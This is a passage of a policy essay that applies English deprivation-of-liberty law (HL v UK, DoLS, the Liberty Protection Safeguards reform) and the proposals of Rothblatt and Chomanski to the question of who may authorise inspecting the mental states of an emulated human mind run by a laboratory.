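The European Court accepted that the staff had acted in good faith and that the medical evidence justified the detention throughout. It still found a breach of Article 5, because no rules set out who could propose such an admission, for what purpose, on what evidence or for how long, and HL had no representative. Quoting Lord Steyn, one of the British judges who had heard the case, the court held that procedural safeguards exist to protect people against "misjudgments and professional lapses".

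The government replied that HL could have challenged the hospital in court afterwards. The European Court answered that Article 5 requires both proper rules beforehand and a court review later. It also thought the review available in 1997 too weak, because English judges asked only whether the doctors had been unreasonable, not whether HL still needed to be in hospital. An operator who promised to keep perfect records of every reading, and to show them to any judge who asked, would offer Joan only the later review.

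HL's case was about liberty, but reading Joan mainly concerns privacy, which Article 8 protects. English judges are still working out what Article 8 requires when carers watch someone closely without depriving them of their liberty. In the case of BM, the autistic boy with three staff, Solicitors Journal reports that the judge was satisfied because BM had a social worker, regular reviews of his care plan and an independent reviewing officer. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that the same judge has since returned to the question in a case about twin sisters. An emulation would have no social worker or independent reviewing officer like BM's.

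The staff should not need outside permission to ask Joan how she is or to look at her when she holds her head. An alarm that reports only distress might run under a plan that an outsider has approved once and checks from time to time. The staff should need outside permission each time they decode a named state, read the contents of her thoughts or take a full-state read, because they cannot unlearn what they find out.

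### What happens when a care home applies

Ministers brought the safeguards fully into force in April 2009, as Schedule A1 to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Suppose Mr Hale now tries to leave his care home most evenings and staff keep bringing him back. He objects, so he probably still needs the safeguards, although AGNI has removed many contented residents from their scope. The manager must ask the local council for a standard authorisation. If Mr Hale's confinement cannot wait for the council's answer, the manager can issue an urgent authorisation lasting up to seven days. In exceptional circumstances, the council can extend it once, by up to seven more days.

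The council then checks six requirements, which the government's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS) data collection* (2025) lists for the officials who record them.

1. He is at least 18.
2. He has a mental disorder.
3. He lacks capacity to decide whether to be in the home for his care.
4. The plan does not conflict with a valid advance decision, or with a decision by his attorney or deputy.
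5. The safeguards, rather than the Mental Health Act 1983, are the right law for his case.
6. Confinement is in his best interests, necessary to prevent harm to him and proportionate to the risk.

At least two people must carry out the assessments. A doctor with experience of mental disorder assesses the second requirement, and a best interests assessor, often a social worker who has no part in Mr Hale's care, assesses the sixth. The best interests assessor meets him, reads his care plan, consults his daughter and recommends how long the authorisation should last, up to a maximum of 12 months. She can also recommend conditions, such as a daily walk outside.

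Once the council grants the authorisation, it must appoint a representative for him, usually a relative or friend, or a paid representative if he has nobody suitable. The representative keeps in touch with him and can ask for a review or go to court on his behalf. An independent advocate can also help him and an unpaid representative. The council must review the authorisation if one of the six requirements may no longer be met.

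Under section 21A, Mr Hale can ask the Court of Protection to change or end the authorisation, and he gets legal aid for this whatever his income. The court can also call for a report from a Court of Protection Visitor, who may interview him in private and copy his care records.

### Fitting the roles to Joan

Joan's operator could own the machine she runs on, look after her, want the data and have the only tools that can read her. The safeguards address a milder conflict of interest. When a council receives an application from a care home it runs, it may not use its own employee as the best interests assessor. By analogy, nobody who works for the laboratory should assess a request to read Joan. The laboratory should not choose the assessor or pay them directly, though every operator could pay a fee into a common fund for assessors.

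The procedure begins with an application, and an operator might not apply. If Mr Hale's manager did not apply, his daughter could ask the council to investigate, because she can see the locked door. Nobody visits Joan, and a reading leaves no visible mark. The law would therefore have to make operators register an emulation before starting it.

A care home manager can lock a door without authority, but engineers could prevent an operator from reading Joan's states without authority by splitting the decryption key between the operator and the authorising body when they first create her. Neither could then read her states alone.

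Most of the six requirements have an equivalent for Joan. The fourth would bind the operator to any refusal Joan had made while she could decide. The fifth prevents a hospital or care home from using the safeguards when another law should govern Mr Hale's confinement. An assessor could use the same requirement to catch a request to inspect Joan that is really about research or about protecting the laboratory's network, and send it to be judged under the rules for that purpose.

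A friend or relative of the volunteer could represent her, but if they called once a week, she would experience more than a year and a half between calls. Another emulation running at her speed could keep her company during that time, provided it did not depend on the same operator.

Private interviews would be the hardest part to reproduce. A visitor can ask Mr Hale's manager to leave the room, but an operator could record everything Joan said without being present. The visitor would need to move Joan temporarily to a court-controlled computer and confirm that no copy was still running in the laboratory. The equivalent of the care records would be a log of every reading, with its purpose and result. Someone other than the operator should hold the log, because the operator could delete important entries.

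### A century between reviews

Every time limit in the safeguards assumes that the person and the official experience time at the same rate. Joan runs at 100 times normal speed, so it matters a great deal whether the law measures time by her clock or the official's.

| Period | Counted in laboratory time, Joan lives through | Counted in Joan's time, the laboratory has |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days (urgent authorisation) | 1 year 11 months | 1 hour 41 minutes |
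| 21 days (time allowed for a standard decision) | 5 years 9 months | 5 hours 2 minutes |
| 12 months (longest standard authorisation) | 100 years | 3 days 16 hours |

Measuring these time limits in laboratory time is clearly wrong for her. An operator who issued himself an urgent authorisation could inspect her for almost two years of her life before anyone else considered it, and one standard authorisation could last her longer than a human lifetime.

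Counting only in Joan's time would create a different loophole. If the operator paused her, her clock would stop, and he could read the paused file for years under an authorisation for seven of her days. An authorisation should therefore end as soon as either her clock or the ordinary clock reaches the limit.

Reviewers also need time to work. If the law required a review every seven days of Joan's life, one would fall due about every 1 hour 41 minutes. A two-hour review would last more than eight days for her, so the next would fall due before it ended. Slowing her to normal speed during each review would solve this if she lived alone. But any neighbours running at full speed would live through more than three months for every day she spent with an assessor, so she might reasonably prefer fewer reviews.

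Emulated reviewers could keep up with the inspections. But a thousand copies of one careful assessor would share her blind spots, so their agreement would add little to her opinion alone. They would also depend on the operator of their computers. It would be safer to use them to sort the cases and let someone the operator could not edit decide whether to intrude.

### How the system coped with numbers

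Applications rose from about 13,700 in the year before *Cheshire West* to 195,840 in 2015–16 and 364,900 in 2024–25, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026). Councils hired assessors and completed more cases almost every year, but 118,850 applications were still waiting at the end of March 2025.

By law, a council has 21 days to decide a standard application. In 2024–25, councils met that limit in 21.1% of the standard cases they completed. This was slightly better than the year before, but performance had been poor for years. Local Government Lawyer's *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards in England continue to rise* reports 24% for 2020–21. Counting urgent cases as well, the average application took 126 days to complete, which for Joan would be a wait of 34 and a half years.

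Two other official figures are more worrying for emulations. Of the applications that councils completed, 50.3% closed without a single assessment. People die, move or go home before an assessor reaches them. And 58% of all applications came with an urgent authorisation, so managers now usually rely on an exception that lets them approve their own decisions. An emulation's operator with the same power would probably use it just as often.

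Councils granted 97.5% of the applications they fully assessed. Homes may nearly always apply for good reasons, or assessors may refuse too rarely. The figure doesn't show which, and it leaves out the conditions that assessors attach, which may help residents more than refusals would. A system for emulations should record how often assessors narrow requests as well as how often they reject them.

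In 2018 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined proposals to reform the safeguards and described a "widespread consensus that the scheme is broken". Parliament then passed the *Mental Capacity (Amendment) Act 2019* to replace the scheme with the Liberty Protection Safeguards, which would also cover 16- and 17-year-olds and people living outside hospitals and care homes. They would reduce the six assessments to three and reserve a specialist's scrutiny mainly for people who object. The first authorisation and the first renewal could each last up to a year, and any later renewal up to three years.

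Ministers planned to start the new scheme in 2020, postponed it several times and in 2023 put it off until after the next election. The law firm Browne Jacobson reports that in October 2025 the government promised a consultation in the first half of 2026. In June 2026 BIHR's *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies* still listed the consultation as expected that year, and the scheme was still not in force.

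AGNI may reduce the pressure for reform. Before the ruling, officials estimated that accepting a resident's contentment as consent would cut annual applications in England and Wales from 350,000 to 250,000. That would still be far more than the 159,665 that English councils fully assessed in 2024–25. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "deprivation of liberty"* (2026) asked the health secretary whether the ruling called for legislation, and warned that significantly fewer people would receive protection. Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* reports that the care minister promised more guidance in the autumn but announced no plans to change the law in response.

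The new scheme saves effort by sending the specialists to people who object. This would suit emulations badly, because an emulation cannot object to a reading that nobody has told it about. Joan would also experience three years in the laboratory as three centuries.

### Minds that an operator can copy

England's backlog grew because judges widened a definition and many old people need care, but an operator could create a backlog in an afternoon by copying an emulated mind's file.

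Suppose each emulation runs continuously at Joan's speed and has one full assessment a year by its own clock, or 100 in each laboratory year. About 1,600 emulations would then need as many full assessments a year as all of England's councils completed in 2024–25. If each emulation were reviewed every seven days by its own clock, 31 emulations would need that many reviews.

Assessors could save some work by grouping copies. If engineers find that a bad scan has damaged the hearing of 500 identical copies, one expert report on the fault could serve for all of them. But assessors cannot group the copies' wishes for long, because after one day in the laboratory each copy has had more than three months of separate experience. One might have come to trust the staff and another might be terrified of them. NHS England's warning against using a technology on a whole ward as a "blanket approach" would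 apply to the copies too.

An operator could run a copy of Joan for ten minutes, which the copy would experience as nearly 17 hours, and delete it before anyone opened his application. Half of DoLS cases also close without an assessment, but here the operator would decide when the case closes. Operators must therefore get permission before starting a short-lived copy.

Residents usually stay confined while they wait for an assessor, so they go without safeguards during the delay. If operators could likewise read emulations while awaiting authorisation, a large backlog would remove the safeguards in practice. But if operators had to wait, an emulation in pain might go years without help. Keeping the alarm running in the meantime, and slowing or pausing any emulation whose alarm sounded, would limit both harms.

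A better remedy is to limit the number of emulations. Care homes cannot reasonably turn residents away when the council is short of assessors, because the residents already exist and need somewhere to live. An operator chooses how many emulations to start and how fast to run them, so he should start only as many as the reviewers can look after, or run them more slowly. Nobody is worse off for having to wait to exist, but an emulation that suffers unnoticed is. The limit is therefore justified, even though some people would object that it denies life to minds that would have been happy.

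### Rothblatt's guardians

Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who writes about digital minds, would give a new emulation a guardian. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, sets out her proposal, which covers consent to creating and testing a mind but not to reading it. Because the mind cannot consent to its own creation, she proposes that a research ethics committee, a certified "cyberpsychiatrist" or a lawyer could consent on its behalf and attach conditions. The guardian must put the mind's interests ahead of the experiment's success.

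She also proposes approval in stages, as in drug trials, where a few volunteers take a tiny dose before anyone takes a full one. A committee would first allow a small part of a mind to run for a short time, and allow more only if the results showed no pain or fear. If the equipment detected a serious problem, staff would put the mind into a "sleep-mode".

The stages transfer well to inspection. An authorising body could allow Joan's staff to run one alarm for a day, look at how often it was wrong, and only then consider a decoder. Rothblatt's guardian fits capacity law less well. Rothblatt's committee could both approve research and consent to it on a participant's behalf, but the Act's research rules let nobody consent for a participant who lacks capacity.

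Her plan also depends on inspection, because somebody has to detect the pain that triggers the sleep-mode. The guardian is therefore the person most likely to request a reading, which makes them a poor choice as the only person who can authorise one.

Rothblatt expects the first emulated minds to appear with little or no formal protection. She argues that regulators will not believe there is anyone to protect until such minds have persuaded the public, and that by then the experiments will be over. This is a good reason for a laboratory to accept outside checks before the law requires them.

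### Chomanski's doubts about protectors

Chomanski thinks guardians and committees are the weak point. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that a man called Balthasar controls a device in the child's body that can change its personality or kill it. If everyone could be relied on to act justly, Balthasar could accept. Among cruel people he could not, and no institution would help, because cruel people would staff it. In our world most people, including officials, are mainly self-interested, so the answer depends on whether institutions give them an incentive to protect the child.

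He applies this to three familiar institutions. Interest groups could capture a body that licensed people to create emulations and use it to favour themselves. Child-protection services have power over families, but he cites several studies that found mandatory reporting and investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Researchers have not even agreed on how to measure whether ethics committees protect anyone.

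His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Children whose families are investigated are usually already in more trouble than others, which makes any benefit of investigation hard to detect. We don't know how to measure committees, which is a reason to find out but little evidence about whether emulations would be better off without them. HL's case also counts against his argument. Before HL was formally detained, he depended on the goodwill of people who meant well. His detention brought a public procedure that, though flawed, gave his lawyers a way to bring in outsiders.

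Chomanski is right, though, that a single protector can fail and leave no one to take its place. He borrows the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's account of vulnerability, in which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. So the law can protect Joan by limiting the operator's freedom, as DoLS limits a care home's, or someone can give her other people to turn to.

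Chomanski would rather emulations had several possible protectors. Emulations that earned money could pay private agencies to protect them, and could switch agencies if one served them badly. Because the agencies would compete for customers, they would look for emulations in trouble, and might find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes by treating them well.

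This might work for a competent emulation with a job, but Joan can barely answer yes or no. She cannot earn money, compare agencies or cancel a contract. Chomanski admits that emulated animals could not use his market for similar reasons, and neither could any emulation found unable to decide under capacity law. He suggests that if an emulation is the same person as the volunteer, the volunteer could hire an agency before the scan. That would help, much as appointing an attorney does. But after the scan, the client could no longer complain or leave, so competition would not give the agency a reason to serve her well when she most needed it.

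Leaving is also difficult. To move Joan to another country, someone would copy her to a new computer and delete the original, and she would have to trust the operator to carry out the deletion. An agency that promised to detect her distress would also need to read her, and it would have a commercial reason to find problems.

### Suing on an emulation's behalf

Chomanski proposes using private lawsuits to protect emulated animals. Anyone with legal standing could sue an operator who abused an emulation and keep part of the damages. The threat of a lawsuit would deter operators, and the share of damages would encourage people to look for abuse. The same system could cover Joan.

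HL's case shows that such a lawsuit can change the law for everyone in the same position. His cousin brought the English case on his behalf, and Mr E instructed the solicitor who took it to Strasbourg. But the European Court awarded HL no damages, holding that its finding against the government was compensation enough, and reimbursed only part of his costs. Somebody suing for a share of the money would have earned nothing. The people who sued wanted him home, and a new emulation may have nobody like that.

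Chomanski acknowledges that rewards could backfire, because those who sue would profit from abuse and might want it to happen. He thinks companies selling liability insurance to operators could help limit this. He has no solution to a race to the bottom, in which countries narrow their definition of abuse to attract research.

Lawsuits over inspection also have the problem that a claim about one reading could easily lead to several more, in front of more people. To prove that the staff had hurt Joan, or had read more than they claimed, her own side would want her states as evidence, and the operator's lawyers would ask to examine them too. Courts could instead presume that an unlogged reading was unlawful and fix the damages in advance, so that nobody would have to look inside her to decide the case.

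Lawsuits and competing agencies are better as additions to a public authority than as replacements for it. An independent public body should hold part of the key and decide whether the staff may read Joan, because that decision has to come before any harm and she cannot shop around for someone to make it. She should have some choice over who represents her, or the volunteer should have chosen for her, and Chomanski's competition between agencies could be useful here. Anyone who discovers an unauthorised reading should be able to sue. A laboratory could set up most of this by contract before its first scan, including an agreement to give up its half of the key if it breaks the rules.
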